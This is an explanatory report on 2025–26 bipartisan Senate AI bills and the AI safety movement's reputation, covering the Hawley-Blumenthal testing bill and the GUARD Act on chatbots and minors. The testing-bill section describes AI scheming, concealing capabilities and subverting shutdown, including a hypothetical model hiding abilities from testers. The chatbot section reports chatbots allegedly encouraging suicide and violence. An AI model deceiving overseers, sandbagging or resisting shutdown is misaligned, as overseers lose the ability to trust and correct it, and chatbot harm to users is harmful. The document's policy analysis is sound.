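# Bipartisan Senate bills on advanced AI and the reputation of the AI safety movement

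## What does it mean to say that AI safety has a toxic name in Washington?

The AI safety movement consists of the researchers, organisations and funders whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced AI. They worry about misuse, such as help with building biological weapons, and about loss of control, in which an AI system acts in ways its operators cannot direct or stop. Since about 2023 they have pressed Washington for rules on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Much of their money comes from donors in effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to choose how to do the most good. Opponents call members of the AI safety movement "doomers". Some observers say AI safety has a toxic name in Washington, meaning that its ties to effective altruism and the "doomer" label have reduced the movement's influence there.

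In 2025, Republican and Democratic senators nevertheless introduced bills together on the testing of advanced AI, on chatbots and minors, and on liability and whistleblowers. The sponsors included Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Josh Hawley of Missouri, a populist Republican who is hostile to large technology companies and willing to regulate them. People mean different things when they say that AI safety has a toxic name, and whether such bills count against the claim depends on which meaning they intend.

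### Effective altruism, its main AI funder and the word "doomer"

Effective altruism first focused on global poverty. The philosopher Peter Singer argued in 1972 that anyone who would ruin good clothes to save a drowning child should also give up comforts to save lives abroad, since distance makes no moral difference. According to The Standard's *Effective Altruism*, the organised movement grew from two later projects. Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had worked in finance, launched the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2007, and two years later the Oxford philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord began asking people to give away at least a tenth of their income. The movement's interest in AI came from longtermism, the view that protecting future generations from catastrophe should be a top priority, and from the neighbouring "rationalist" community, which formed online around the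 writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. He was already arguing in the 2000s that an AI far cleverer than people might kill everyone.

The largest donor to this cause is Open Philanthropy, which was renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025. It works closely with the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Coefficient Giving (2025) reports directing more than $4 billion to all causes since 2014. It made AI safety a priority in 2016, according to Techdirt's *Effective Altruism’s Bait-and-Switch*, a hostile history of the movement. *The new think tanks influencing AI policy in Washington* (Matsakis, 2023) reports that the organization had spent more than $330 million on preventing harm from future AI models by October 2023.

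By then the movement's reputation had suffered. The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a court later sentenced its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, effective altruism's best-known donor, to 25 years in prison for fraud. Matsakis describes one early reaction in Washington. In 2023, Daniel Colson, who had once helped run a project that aimed to start effective altruist groups at every college, was heading a new institute lobbying on catastrophic AI risk and trying to distance himself from the movement.

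The word "doomer" predates the AI debate. In the 2000s it circulated on internet forums among people who expected oil shortages to bring down industrial society, and writers later applied it to climate pessimists. In the AI debate it is a hostile label for people who warn that AI could destroy humanity. People apply it broadly, both to Yudkowsky, who wants to halt the race to superintelligence, and to Dario Amodei, whose company Anthropic is in that race. The chipmaker Nvidia has also used the label.

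### Who attacks the movement, and on what evidence

The dispute over the movement's place in Congress goes back at least to a Politico investigation of October 2023. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarised its finding that Open Philanthropy was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Blumenthal had one of these fellows, as did each of then Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer's three lieutenants on AI legislation: the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. The practice was legal under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970, which lets nonprofits pay for such staff. Critics cited by Politico feared that the fellows would turn Congress towards long-term risks and away from immediate rules for technology companies. They also saw a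 conflict of interest in the funder's ties to OpenAI and Anthropic.

Some months later, Politico quoted an anonymous biosecurity researcher who called the funders' presence in policy circles "an epic infiltration", and VentureBeat repeated the phrase. VentureBeat also interviewed people outside the movement. One of them, Mark Beall, a former head of AI policy at the Defense Department, said that officials there had worked on AI safety long before effective altruists arrived, and that anyone who thought those officials were dupes was wrong. His reply matters for the 2025 bills because it means that a senator could come to worry about dangerous AI without any help from the movement.

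In November 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused the movement of turning the public against AI companies, whereas Politico's sources had feared that it would spare them. In a post on X he attributed American distrust of AI to a "Doomer Industrial Complex" that effective altruist billionaires had financed with $1 billion. His evidence, described in *You don’t hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025), came largely from Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has mapped hundreds of groups that favour strict regulation or a moratorium. She traces much of their money to a few donors, among them Moskovitz, the early Skype employee Jaan Tallinn and Bankman-Fried. Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought that AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

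A spokesperson for Open Philanthropy replied that AI had enormous potential and posed unprecedented risks, that leaders across the political spectrum shared this view, and that the organisation supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on those risks. Sacks's case is solid on the funding record but weak on the claim that the money shaped public opinion, since a gap between two countries' polls can have many causes. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, told Roytburg that most people fear cheating, bias and job loss. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* cites a similar finding from the Seismic Foundation, which is part of the safety movement, that the public ranked existential risk lowest among its concerns about AI. This suggests that any donor effort to make Americans fear extinction had mostly not succeeded.

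Open Philanthropy changed its name to Coefficient Giving about a week after Sacks's post. *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) attributes the change to the organisation now working with many donors. Its communications director had made reviewing its public image a priority on joining in the summer of 2024, more than a year before the post. That review cannot have been a response to Sacks, though it may well have been partly about reputation.

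In late 2025 the conservative Washington Examiner wrote about the fellows again in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. The article concerns the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which trains technology specialists and places them in government. Open Philanthropy gave Horizon its first $2.9 million, and Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation gave it $11.8 million in 2023. One fellow worked for Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican who later introduced the GAIN AI Act, which would give American customers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Many effective altruists favour export controls on chips, but so do national security hawks with no interest in the movement. Banks's office did not say whether the fellow worked on the bill. An official at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the arrangement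 a conflict of interest. Horizon answered that it takes no policy positions, does not screen fellows for ideology and leaves their work to the host office.

By the newspaper's count, Horizon had placed nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. This suggests that some Republican offices are willing to work with the movement, but it is weaker evidence than it looks because fellowships draw little public attention. An office that accepts free expertise in private may still refuse to appear in public with the fellowship's funders.

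The attacks of September 2026 came from more senior figures. Scribner (2026), in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*, reported that the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X and that Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. Curi and Caputo (2026), in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*, described a memo they had obtained that was circulating in the White House. In it, a Trump political adviser from outside the government wrote that effective altruism "built the AI-doom pipeline" and puts "shrimp over families", a gibe at its work on animal welfare. Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*, reported that critics of the campaign consider it a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

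Curi and Caputo also report a more concrete consequence. Some months earlier, when Anthropic staff asked about a meeting between Amodei and the president, White House officials advised against it because Amodei was "a little too weird" for Trump. Effective altruism is only one possible reason for that advice. The same officials and their allies thought that Anthropic employed too many Democrats and veterans of the Biden administration, and Amodei denies belonging to the effective altruism movement.

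Most of these critics do not claim that a toxic name has reduced the movement's influence. Politico's sources and Sacks complain that it has too much. The claim about the name comes from elsewhere. One essay by opponents, *The Past and Future of AI Safety*, portrays effective altruists as the latest in a line of California radicals whom the country has left behind. It quotes an article that called their sway over Scott Wiener, the state senator behind California's AI safety bill SB 1047, "toxic". Sympathisers also suspect that the name does harm. A post on the movement's own forum, *Anthropic is not being consistently candid*, suggests that Anthropic may play down its connections to the movement because the brand has "negative associations" in some circles. Both pieces offer impressions, and neither identifies a vote or co-sponsor lost because of the name.

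### Three versions of the toxicity claim

The strongest version of the claim, which can be called the policy version, is that association with the AI safety movement causes the policies themselves to fail. If a Republican sponsored a bill on testing frontier AI, rivals could say he was doing the bidding of Californian billionaires. If this version is true, few Republicans should sponsor such bills, and those who do should back away once somebody points out the connection. Bills that regulate the same companies on matters far from the movement's concerns should attract Republicans more easily. This version is the easiest to test because sponsors' names are public.

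Some evidence from the autumn of 2026 already counts against the policy version of the claim. Nate Soares, co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is a very clear example of a "doomer", and he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, the blogger thezvi relays Soares's account of a Washington meeting that was planned with one representative, but about six members of Congress came with urgent questions. However, thezvi adds that the new interest was especially among Democrats, while the policy version is mainly about Republicans.

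In the credit version, the bad name hurts the organisations that bear it, but their ideas still spread and other people get the credit. Bills would contain what safety researchers have long asked for, and the sponsors would thank parents' groups, churches or unions. The behaviour of Colson and Anthropic fits this version. So does an alliance that the Philadelphia Inquirer describes, in which Steve Bannon, Glenn Beck, Ralph Nader and Bernie Sanders endorsed a common declaration on AI without necessarily sharing the movement's worst fears. But sponsors would also not mention the movement if it had contributed nothing. Supporting the credit version requires tracing an idea from a safety group into a bill, through shared wording, a witness at a hearing or a staff member.

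The name may also matter only to the few people who can stop a bill, such as a committee chair, a party leader or the president's advisers. If so, senators of both parties would introduce bills freely, but these gatekeepers would stall them. The White House memo shows that at least some people near the president do care about the name. But a gatekeeper might also stall a bill because AI companies oppose it or because he thinks it would help China. A stalled bill therefore supports this version of the claim only if the person who stalled it cited the movement as a reason, or gave better treatment to similar bills not associated with it.

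### Why introducing a bill is cheap and passing one is costly

A senator can introduce a bill without anyone's permission. Staff draft the text, often with the Senate's own lawyers, and the senator submits it. A co-sponsor only has to add a name. The senator gets a press release and a public position in return for some staff time and any embarrassment the subject causes. Introducing a bill is therefore fair evidence that a senator isn't too embarrassed to be associated with its subject, but weak evidence of how much effort the senator will put into the bill.

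The presiding officer then refers the bill to the committee responsible for its subject. Most bills never get past this stage. The committee's chair decides whether to hold a hearing and whether to hold a markup, the meeting where members amend a bill and vote on it. A chair who wants to stop a bill can leave it off the agenda without explaining why.

If the committee approves the bill, it can go to the full Senate, where the majority leader largely controls the timetable. Passage takes a simple majority, but opponents can prolong debate indefinitely unless 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Republicans began the 2025–26 Congress with 53 seats, so a contested bill needed Democratic votes. Bills with sponsors in both parties therefore have an advantage, but the leader must still be willing to schedule them, and a single contested bill can take up days of floor time.

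Senators often avoid that burden through unanimous consent, which passes a bill without a recorded vote. The leaders ask every office whether it objects. If none does, the bill passes in moments, but one senator's objection is enough to block it. Senators also commonly attach a bill to legislation that Congress has to pass. The Washington Examiner reports that they added Banks's chip bill to their version of the annual defence act this way. Negotiators for the two chambers can still remove such a passage.

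The House of Representatives must pass the same text, and its leaders control their own agenda. The president can then sign the bill or veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. His opposition usually affects a bill much earlier, because leaders of his own party seldom give floor time to a bill he has promised to reject.

All of this has to happen within one two-year Congress, and fewer than one in twenty introduced bills become law. The Congress that received the 2025 bills ends on 3 January 2027. Any of those bills not enacted by then lapses, however many sponsors it has, and its supporters have to reintroduce it.

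## What would the Hawley-Blumenthal bill on testing advanced AI do?

The bill would require developers of the largest AI models to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing them. Hawley introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) for himself and Blumenthal on 29 September 2025, and it went to the Senate Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. Its stated purpose is to give Congress the "empirical data, lessons, and insights" it needs to regulate AI later. The bill would make testing compulsory at once but leave a later law to decide which models are too dangerous to sell.

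FedScoop's *Energy Department would host AI risk program under Senate bill* contrasts the Hawley-Blumenthal bill with President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which put removing barriers to AI development ahead of safety rules. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that the two senators were still asking congressional leaders for a vote a year after introducing the bill.

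### Which models and developers the bill covers

The bill applies to any AI system whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations, a one followed by 26 zeros. An operation is a single step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. Training a large language model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, as it processes text in small pieces called tokens. By a common rule of thumb, this takes about six operations for every weight and every token:

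operations ≈ 6 × weights × tokens

Training a model with one trillion weights on 20 trillion tokens of text would take 6 × 10¹² × 2 × 10¹³ = 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, so the bill would cover it. Training a model half that size on the same text would take 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the bill's threshold. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes the threshold as deliberately high, so that it covers frontier models but not routine commercial AI.

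The Secretary of Energy could propose a different definition by rule. The new definition would take effect only if Congress approved it by enacting a joint resolution, which has to pass both chambers and go to the president like an ordinary bill.

A covered developer is anyone who designs, codes, produces, owns or substantially modifies such a system for use in interstate or foreign commerce. The definition includes "taking steps to initiate a training run", so a company could have duties before its model exists. Deploying a system means releasing it, selling it or otherwise giving access to it "outside the custody of the developer". This includes open-source release, in which a developer publishes the weights for anyone to download. A company that uses a new model only internally, for instance to write code for its successor, is not deploying it.

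### What developers would have to do

The Secretary of Energy would have 90 days after the bill became law to set up an Advanced Artificial Intelligence Evaluation Program within the department. Every covered developer would have to take part and supply, on request, the materials the program needs. These may include a model's code, weights and training data, the software through which people use it, and detailed information about its design and training.

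Nobody could deploy an advanced system without meeting both of these duties. A violation would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, with no maximum. The fine would apply to unlawful deployment and to any developer that refuses to take part or withholds materials, even if it has not released anything.

The bill's drafting has some gaps. Developers' duties would begin when the bill became law, even though the programme might not exist for another 90 days. The bill does not exempt models already on the market, set a deadline for the department to finish testing a model, or include a procedure for developers to challenge a request as excessive.

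### What the department would test for

The tests would measure how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". Under the bill, these incidents include loss of control, scheming, the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns the system into a weapon, and threats to critical infrastructure such as power and water. They also include "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets", a different kind of harm that is much harder to test for in a laboratory. An attempt at any of these also counts as an incident.

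The bill's definition of loss of control covers a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction or programming", breaks its designers' rules, changes its own safety constraints without permission, operates beyond its intended scope or pursues goals that its designers or operators did not intend. It also covers a system that "subverts oversight or shutdown mechanisms", or that otherwise behaves unpredictably "so as to be harmful to humanity". Only the last of these categories mentions harm. Read literally, the definition includes a customer-service chatbot that discusses football after its operator told it to discuss only refunds. This matters little while the programme only collects data, but a later law that used the same definition to ban systems prone to loss of control would ban nearly all AI systems.

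The bill defines scheming as "behavior by an AI system to deceive human designers or operators". Its two examples are hiding its true capabilities and objectives, and trying to subvert the mechanisms for overseeing it or shutting it down. Scheming is hard to test for, because a system that hides its abilities may well hide them from the testers.

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has three characteristics or that someone could easily modify to have them. It can work autonomously for long stretches towards broad objectives. It can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains or tasks". And it could change itself in ways that might plausibly "circumvent human control or oversight". Under S. 2938, a system about as capable as a person could qualify, which is a lower bar than many people have in mind. In *Blackburn Announces Growing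 Momentum for TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a supporter of a later Republican bill reserves the term superintelligence for systems that "drastically exceed" human abilities.

To look for these dangers, the department would have to attack the models at least as hard as real-world users are likely to, including by jailbreaking them, which means tricking them into ignoring their safety rules. The bill requires red teams (testers who act as attackers) with skills comparable to those of "sophisticated malicious actors". Where feasible, the department would also arrange blind evaluations and independent assessments by outsiders. Each developer would then receive a formal report on the risks the testers found.

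The bill refers to scheming, superintelligence and "existential threats to humanity", which are central concerns of the safety movement, and its lead sponsor is a populist Republican. This counts against the policy version of the toxicity claim, though introducing a bill is only limited evidence. The sponsors were more careful in public. In the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley, Blumenthal Introduce Bipartisan AI Evaluation Legislation to Put Americans First* (2025), both men talk about civil liberties and jobs, and neither mentions superintelligence or extinction. A memo described in Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* did mention loss of control.

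### The plan for permanent oversight

The testing programme is meant to lead to more lasting federal oversight of advanced AI. Within 360 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary would have to send Congress a detailed plan for that oversight, and update it at least once a year. The plan would have to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements based on the test results. It would also have to outline ways to monitor AI hardware and cloud computing automatically, and suggest whether the work needs more money or a new agency.

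The passage that has attracted most attention concerns superintelligence. If superintelligence "seems likely to arise", the department would have to develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization". The bill would require officials to study nationalization, but Congress would have to pass another law before the government could take over a company. The programme would end seven years after the bill became law unless Congress renewed it.

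Supporters like this forward-looking design. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Sen. Hawley Introduces AI Oversight Legislation* stresses that the programme would produce data to inform later regulation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, published a more detailed endorsement, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025). It gives its author's personal views and calls the bill "a great first step" that would show that mandatory evaluation can work. The author would also like the permanent plan to address superintelligence built outside the United States, since American rules alone would not prevent it.

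### One model from training to release

Suppose the bill is law, the programme is running, and a company is about to train the trillion-weight model from the example above. The company becomes a covered developer when it takes steps to start the training run. Training ends in March, and the company's engineers begin using the model in their own work. The bill allows this because no outsider has access.

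In April the department requests the weights, the code and the training records, and the company supplies them. Red teams try to get the model to help with a weapon and check whether it interferes with attempts to shut it down. In May the company receives a report that the model concealed some of its abilities during testing. The company may still release the model the next day, because it has taken part and supplied what the department requested, and the bill does not require it to fix the problem.

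The department could still slow the release by requesting further materials in May, since the company could not lawfully deploy the model until it had supplied them. But if the company had met every request and the department was slow to finish its report, the bill does not expressly require the company to wait for the report.

Now suppose that the company refuses to hand over the weights and puts the model on sale on 1 June. By the end of 30 June it has deployed the model unlawfully for 30 days, and the minimum fine is

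30 days × $1 million a day = $30 million.

If the company refused the request in May, the days of refusal before 1 June would add to this.

Thirty million dollars is not much to a leading laboratory. Axios reported in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI's revenue was running at nearly $70 billion a year. At that rate, OpenAI would take in $30 million in less than four hours. The minimum fine of $1 million a day would cost it about 0.5% of revenue for as long as the violation lasted, or about 1% if its true revenue were only half the reported figure. Biometric Update wrote that the fine was high enough to stop even the largest companies from treating it as a cost of doing business. That looks doubtful at the minimum rate, although the bill sets no maximum, so the penalty could be heavier. A start-up would find it much harder to pay $365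 million for a year of violations.

The sum is also less certain for an open-source release. A developer publishes the weights once and cannot recall them. The bill leaves unclear whether the release is one day's violation or one that continues for as long as people can download the model.

### How this differs from voluntary testing

The federal government already tests frontier models, but companies can decline the tests and still release their models. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluates models before release under agreements with their developers. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which is not a regulator, as *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock 2026) points out. Under S. 2938, a company that refused to cooperate with the Energy Department could not release its model.

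In June 2026 Trump added another voluntary scheme by executive order. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* explains that the order asks companies to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The testing standards are confidential, and neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or disclose who took part, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had submitted its Astra model. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) adds that the assessment concerns cyber capabilities, and that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The federation considers this a weakness because no outside expert can catch mistakes.

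S. 2938 would cover many dangers besides hacking, give outside assessors a role where feasible, and send the department's findings to Congress every year. But the public might not learn much more than it does now, because much of the testing would be classified and the bill requires reports only to developers and Congress, not publication. Blumenthal said in Hawley's press release that the bill would provide "the public with the information necessary to benefit from AI promises", but the text doesn't guarantee this.

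### Would it amount to licensing?

Critics say the bill would make companies ask the government's permission to sell AI. *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, quotes Dean Ball, a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a technology think tank, who called the bill "a federally mandated veto point on the future of AI". The article also says developers would have to submit their models for "testing and approval". Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* reported that nobody could deploy a model until it met "required safety criteria".

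The bill, S. 2938, contains no approval step and no safety criteria. A developer complies by taking part and handing over materials, whatever the tests find. The bill is considerably milder than the framework the same senators released in the previous Congress. CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, lists a licensing regime under an independent oversight body among that framework's five pillars.

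Ball's phrase is still more accurate than the press reports. Because the Secretary decides what to request and has no deadline, a hostile official could hold up a model for months without formally rejecting it. Patrick Coyle (2025), who writes a blog on security regulation, argues in *Review* that compulsory disclosure backed by fines already amounts to regulation in practice. He thinks it is "certain" to grow into open regulation, and notes that nothing in the bill forbids the department to regulate. "Certain" is too strong, because an agency needs authority from Congress to regulate, and a law doesn't grant that authority just by not forbidding regulation. But the bill does require the department to recommend licensing rules. Anyone who objects to licensing in principle has good reason to oppose the bill now, before a new office exists to argue for licensing.

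Defenders of the bill can reply that the government has already blocked a model without such a law. In June 2026 the administration used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public altogether. Bullock, who favours federal safety legislation, describes this as a "de facto licensing regime" that gave the company no due process. Under S. 2938, developers would at least know their duties in advance, although a president could still use export controls in the same way.

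### Could the department keep the weights safe?

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without paying to train it and strip out its safeguards. The Foundation for American Innovation cited this danger in April 2026 in objecting to Senator Marsha Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act. According to a summary from her office, the draft would create an Energy Department programme with the same name as the one in S. 2938. It would also let the department demand weights as a condition of deployment, so the objection applies equally to S. 2938.

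In the Foundation for American Innovation's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Is a Disaster* (2026), Coyle argues that every extra copy of the weights gives foreign spies another target. The Department of Energy suffered 159 successful cyber intrusions between 2010 and 2014, and Russian intelligence got into its business networks in the SolarWinds attack of 2020. In July 2025 foreign hackers breached the department's Kansas City plant, which makes roughly 80% of the non-nuclear parts in American nuclear weapons. Coyle adds that the bill does not restrict what the department may share, including under the Freedom of Information Act.

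Coyle's worry about public requests seems overstated, because that act already exempts trade secrets and classified information. On theft, the bill's defenders can answer that the department has long guarded nuclear secrets and need not request the weights, since it could test many models on the developer's own computers. The think tank also concedes that AI companies' own security sometimes falls short. But that hardly justifies making another copy, and the bill sets no security standard for materials the department holds. The critics have the better case on theft as the bill is now written. An amendment requiring officials to test models on the developer's premises wherever possible would answer much of it.

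### Could the department do the testing?

The bill gives the Energy Department 90 days and no new money. The Foundation for American Innovation calls the matching provision in Blackburn's draft an "unfunded mandate" and sees no reason to duplicate CAISI, which already works with the leading developers and the national laboratories. In the department's favor, Biometric Update notes that it runs some of the world's most powerful supercomputers and has deep expertise in national security research.

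A more basic difficulty is that nobody yet knows how to test these systems well. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies loss of control, said that test results often reveal little about how a model will behave in other settings. Anka Reuel, who researches evaluations at Stanford, said that the tests are becoming less accurate as AI systems grow more complex. Daniel Ho, also of Stanford, has argued that the government should combine tests before release with reports of what goes wrong afterwards. The bill defines adverse incidents in detail but does not require developers to report them.

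Supporters can respond that weak tests are a reason to begin. Bullock argues that AI may soon require serious federal regulation and that the government cannot build the expertise for it in a few days or even months, so it should start before the need is urgent. This is a good argument for building federal expertise, but it does not show that the Energy Department is the right place for it or that the work can proceed without money. The House draft that Bullock would support with changes authorises $100 million a year for CAISI. Without comparable funding, the Energy Department might collect a lot of sensitive material and learn little from it.

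### Is computing power the right trigger?

Computing power is easier to measure than danger, and models that use more of it tend to be more capable. Biometric Update points out that the relationship is loose. Better training methods can produce large gains without a matching increase in computing power, and some risky systems may fall below the threshold. In the earlier example, the trillion-weight model took 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations. If a rival found a method that needed half as many, it could build an equally capable model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations and have no obligations to the department. The threshold may also catch a large model that poses no unusual danger.

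As a remedy, the bill would let the Secretary propose a new definition, but Congress would have to approve each change by joint resolution. That would be slow in a field where methods change within months. The requirement is useful because it prevents the department from extending its own reach to smaller companies, but it also means that every correction would take as much political effort as passing a bill.

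Some supporters are more concerned about when the duties begin. MIRI objects that the bill requires no disclosure before a company starts training a model or uses it internally, although a superintelligent system could be dangerous before any customer had access to it. This slightly understates the bill, because a company becomes a covered developer by taking steps towards a training run, and the Secretary could arguably request information at that stage. But the Secretary would have to know about the run to ask, and the bill does not require the company to announce it.

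## What do the bills on chatbots, liability and whistleblowers do, and who prompted them?

A month after introducing the testing bill, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act (S. 3062), short for Guidelines for User Age-verification and Responsible Dialogue. It would ban AI companions for anyone under 18. An AI companion is a chatbot that simulates friendship, romance or therapy. The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously in April 2026. Senators also introduced smaller bills in 2025 on whistleblowers, job losses, parental consent for chatbots and lawsuits against AI developers.

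A senator can support any of these bills without believing that AI might escape human control, so the bills reveal less about the AI safety movement's reputation than the testing bill does.

### How bereaved parents prompted the GUARD Act

Sewell Setzer III, who was 14, died by suicide in February 2024 after a long relationship with a chatbot on Character.AI, a service where users create artificial characters and talk to them. His family was among several that settled with Character.AI in January 2026. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide in April 2025 after confiding in ChatGPT, and his family is suing its developer, OpenAI. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* counts at least 75 lawsuits against AI developers over alleged harm from chatbots, many of them involving children.

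In September 2025 Hawley chaired a Senate hearing at which parents described what had happened to their children. The witnesses included Raine's father Matthew, Setzer's mother Megan Garcia, and another mother, Mandi Furniss. Hawley introduced the GUARD Act six weeks later, on 28 October, at a press conference that parents attended. Senator Richard Blumenthal told colleagues that the bill "directly resulted" from his work with Hawley, including that hearing, according to his office's *Blumenthal-Authored Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots Approved*. In its *Statement on the GUARD Act* (2025), Fairplay, a group that campaigns against the marketing of technology to children, also credits Hawley with giving the parents a platform.

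Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) describes a letter the parents sent to the leaders of the Judiciary and Commerce committees just before the Judiciary Committee considered the bill. Several of the parents then watched the vote. The National Parents Union's *NPU Applauds Bipartisan Senate Committee Vote Advancing GUARD Act* (2026) quotes its president, Keri Rodrigues, as saying that parents had spent two years carrying photographs of their dead children into Senate offices.

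Blumenthal also mentioned an older source for the GUARD Act, the regulatory framework that he and Hawley wrote after they began working on AI in 2023. It proposed licensing for powerful models and protection for children. The GUARD Act and the testing bill therefore both draw on this framework, but the parents' testimony explains much better why the chatbot bill appeared when it did.

The deaths and lawsuits are good evidence that chatbots can be dangerous for some children, but poor evidence of how often this happens, and a settlement does not establish that a company caused a death. The sponsors' statistics don't show how often chatbots harm children either. In the Office of Senator Josh Hawley's *Hawley Introduces Bipartisan Bill Protecting Children from AI Chatbots with Parents, Colleagues* (2025), Hawley says that more than 70% of American children use "these AI products", while Chris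 Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, says that nearly 70% of teenagers turn to chatbots "as a substitute for friendship". Neither senator gives a source, and the two claims are very different, since a child can ask a chatbot about homework without using it to replace a friend.

### What the bill requires

The committee replaced the bill's entire text before approving it. The U.S. Senate's *GUARD Act* (2026), the version the committee sent to the full Senate, prints the original text struck through, followed by the new text. Both versions ban AI companions for minors, but they differ considerably in whom they affect.

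The new text defines an AI companion as a chatbot that simulates a lasting relationship or emotional interaction with the user and meets one of two conditions. The first is that it persistently expresses affection or has exchanges "involving emotional disclosures from the user". The second is that it keeps up a persona and presents itself as a sentient being, fictional character or "social entity". The original definition depended on whether the chatbot's design encouraged friendship, companionship or therapeutic conversation.

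Anyone using an AI companion would need an account and proof that they were an adult. Companies could accept a government identity document, age information from a bank, a verified account with an app store or the maker of the user's phone or computer, or any other commercially reasonable method that works. A typed date of birth would not be enough. The law would take effect 180 days after enactment, and on that day companies would have to freeze every existing companion account until its holder passed the check. They would also have to repeat the check periodically.

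The disclosure rules apply to general chatbots as well as companions, and to adults as well as children. A chatbot would have to say at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system, and its developers would have to ensure that it never claims to be human. It could not pose as a licensed therapist, doctor or lawyer. It would also have to tell users regularly that it does not provide medical, legal, financial or psychological services.

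The bill creates two federal crimes, which also apply to all general chatbots. One covers chatbots that engage minors in sexually explicit conduct, or that erotically show or describe such conduct to them. The other covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to commit suicide, injure themselves or attack other people. A company would be guilty only if it knew what its chatbot was doing or showed reckless disregard, which roughly means ignoring a serious risk it knew about. The punishment is a fine, with no prison term.

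The committee changed the following provisions:

| Provision | As introduced, October 2025 | As approved by the committee |
|---|---|---|
| Who must prove their age | Users of any general chatbot | Users of AI companions |
| Notice that the chatbot is AI | At the start and every 30 minutes | At the start |
| Sexual offence | Chatbot poses a risk of soliciting minors | Chatbot engages minors or gives them explicit material |
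| Suicide and violence offence | Chatbot encourages anyone | Chatbot solicits, induces or coerces minors |
| Maximum fine | $100,000 per offence or violation | $250,000 per offence or violation |
| Attorney General's powers | Subpoenas, and any rules the law needs | Rules that add no new duties |

The rewrite removed some protection for adults. NPR describes a lawsuit over Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old who died by suicide in October 2025 after forming a relationship with Google's Gemini chatbot. His family alleges that Gemini encouraged him to commit mass violence. The original offence could have covered a case like this if prosecutors had proved the allegation and Google's state of mind, but the new one could not because Gavalas was an adult.

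Suppose the new version is law, and a father and his 16-year-old daughter both use an app with fictional characters that remember their conversations. On the day the law takes effect, the company freezes both accounts. The father restores his with age information from his bank. The daughter cannot restore hers, and her father cannot consent on her behalf. She can still ask a chatbot that is not an AI companion about her chemistry homework without proving her age.

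### Why press accounts disagree about the fines

Press accounts of the bill differ on the maximum fine because some describe the version that the committee replaced. The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI* and K-12 Dive, an education news site, still reported $100,000 after the committee had voted. Duball's *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate* gave $250,000, which matches the new text. The higher figure applies both to the crimes and to civil violations, such as letting a minor use a companion.

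Some other descriptions are inaccurate. The Record reported that people would have to provide identification or similar data every time they talked to a companion, but the bill requires only periodic checks. The Tech Oversight Project (2026), which campaigns for stricter regulation of technology companies, said that state attorneys general could bring criminal cases, but both versions of the bill let them seek only an injunction, a court order to stop a violation.

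The total cost to a company is hard to estimate because the bill doesn't define a single violation. If each child counted separately, a company that let 1,000 minors use its companion would face a maximum civil penalty of

1,000 × $250,000 = $250 million.

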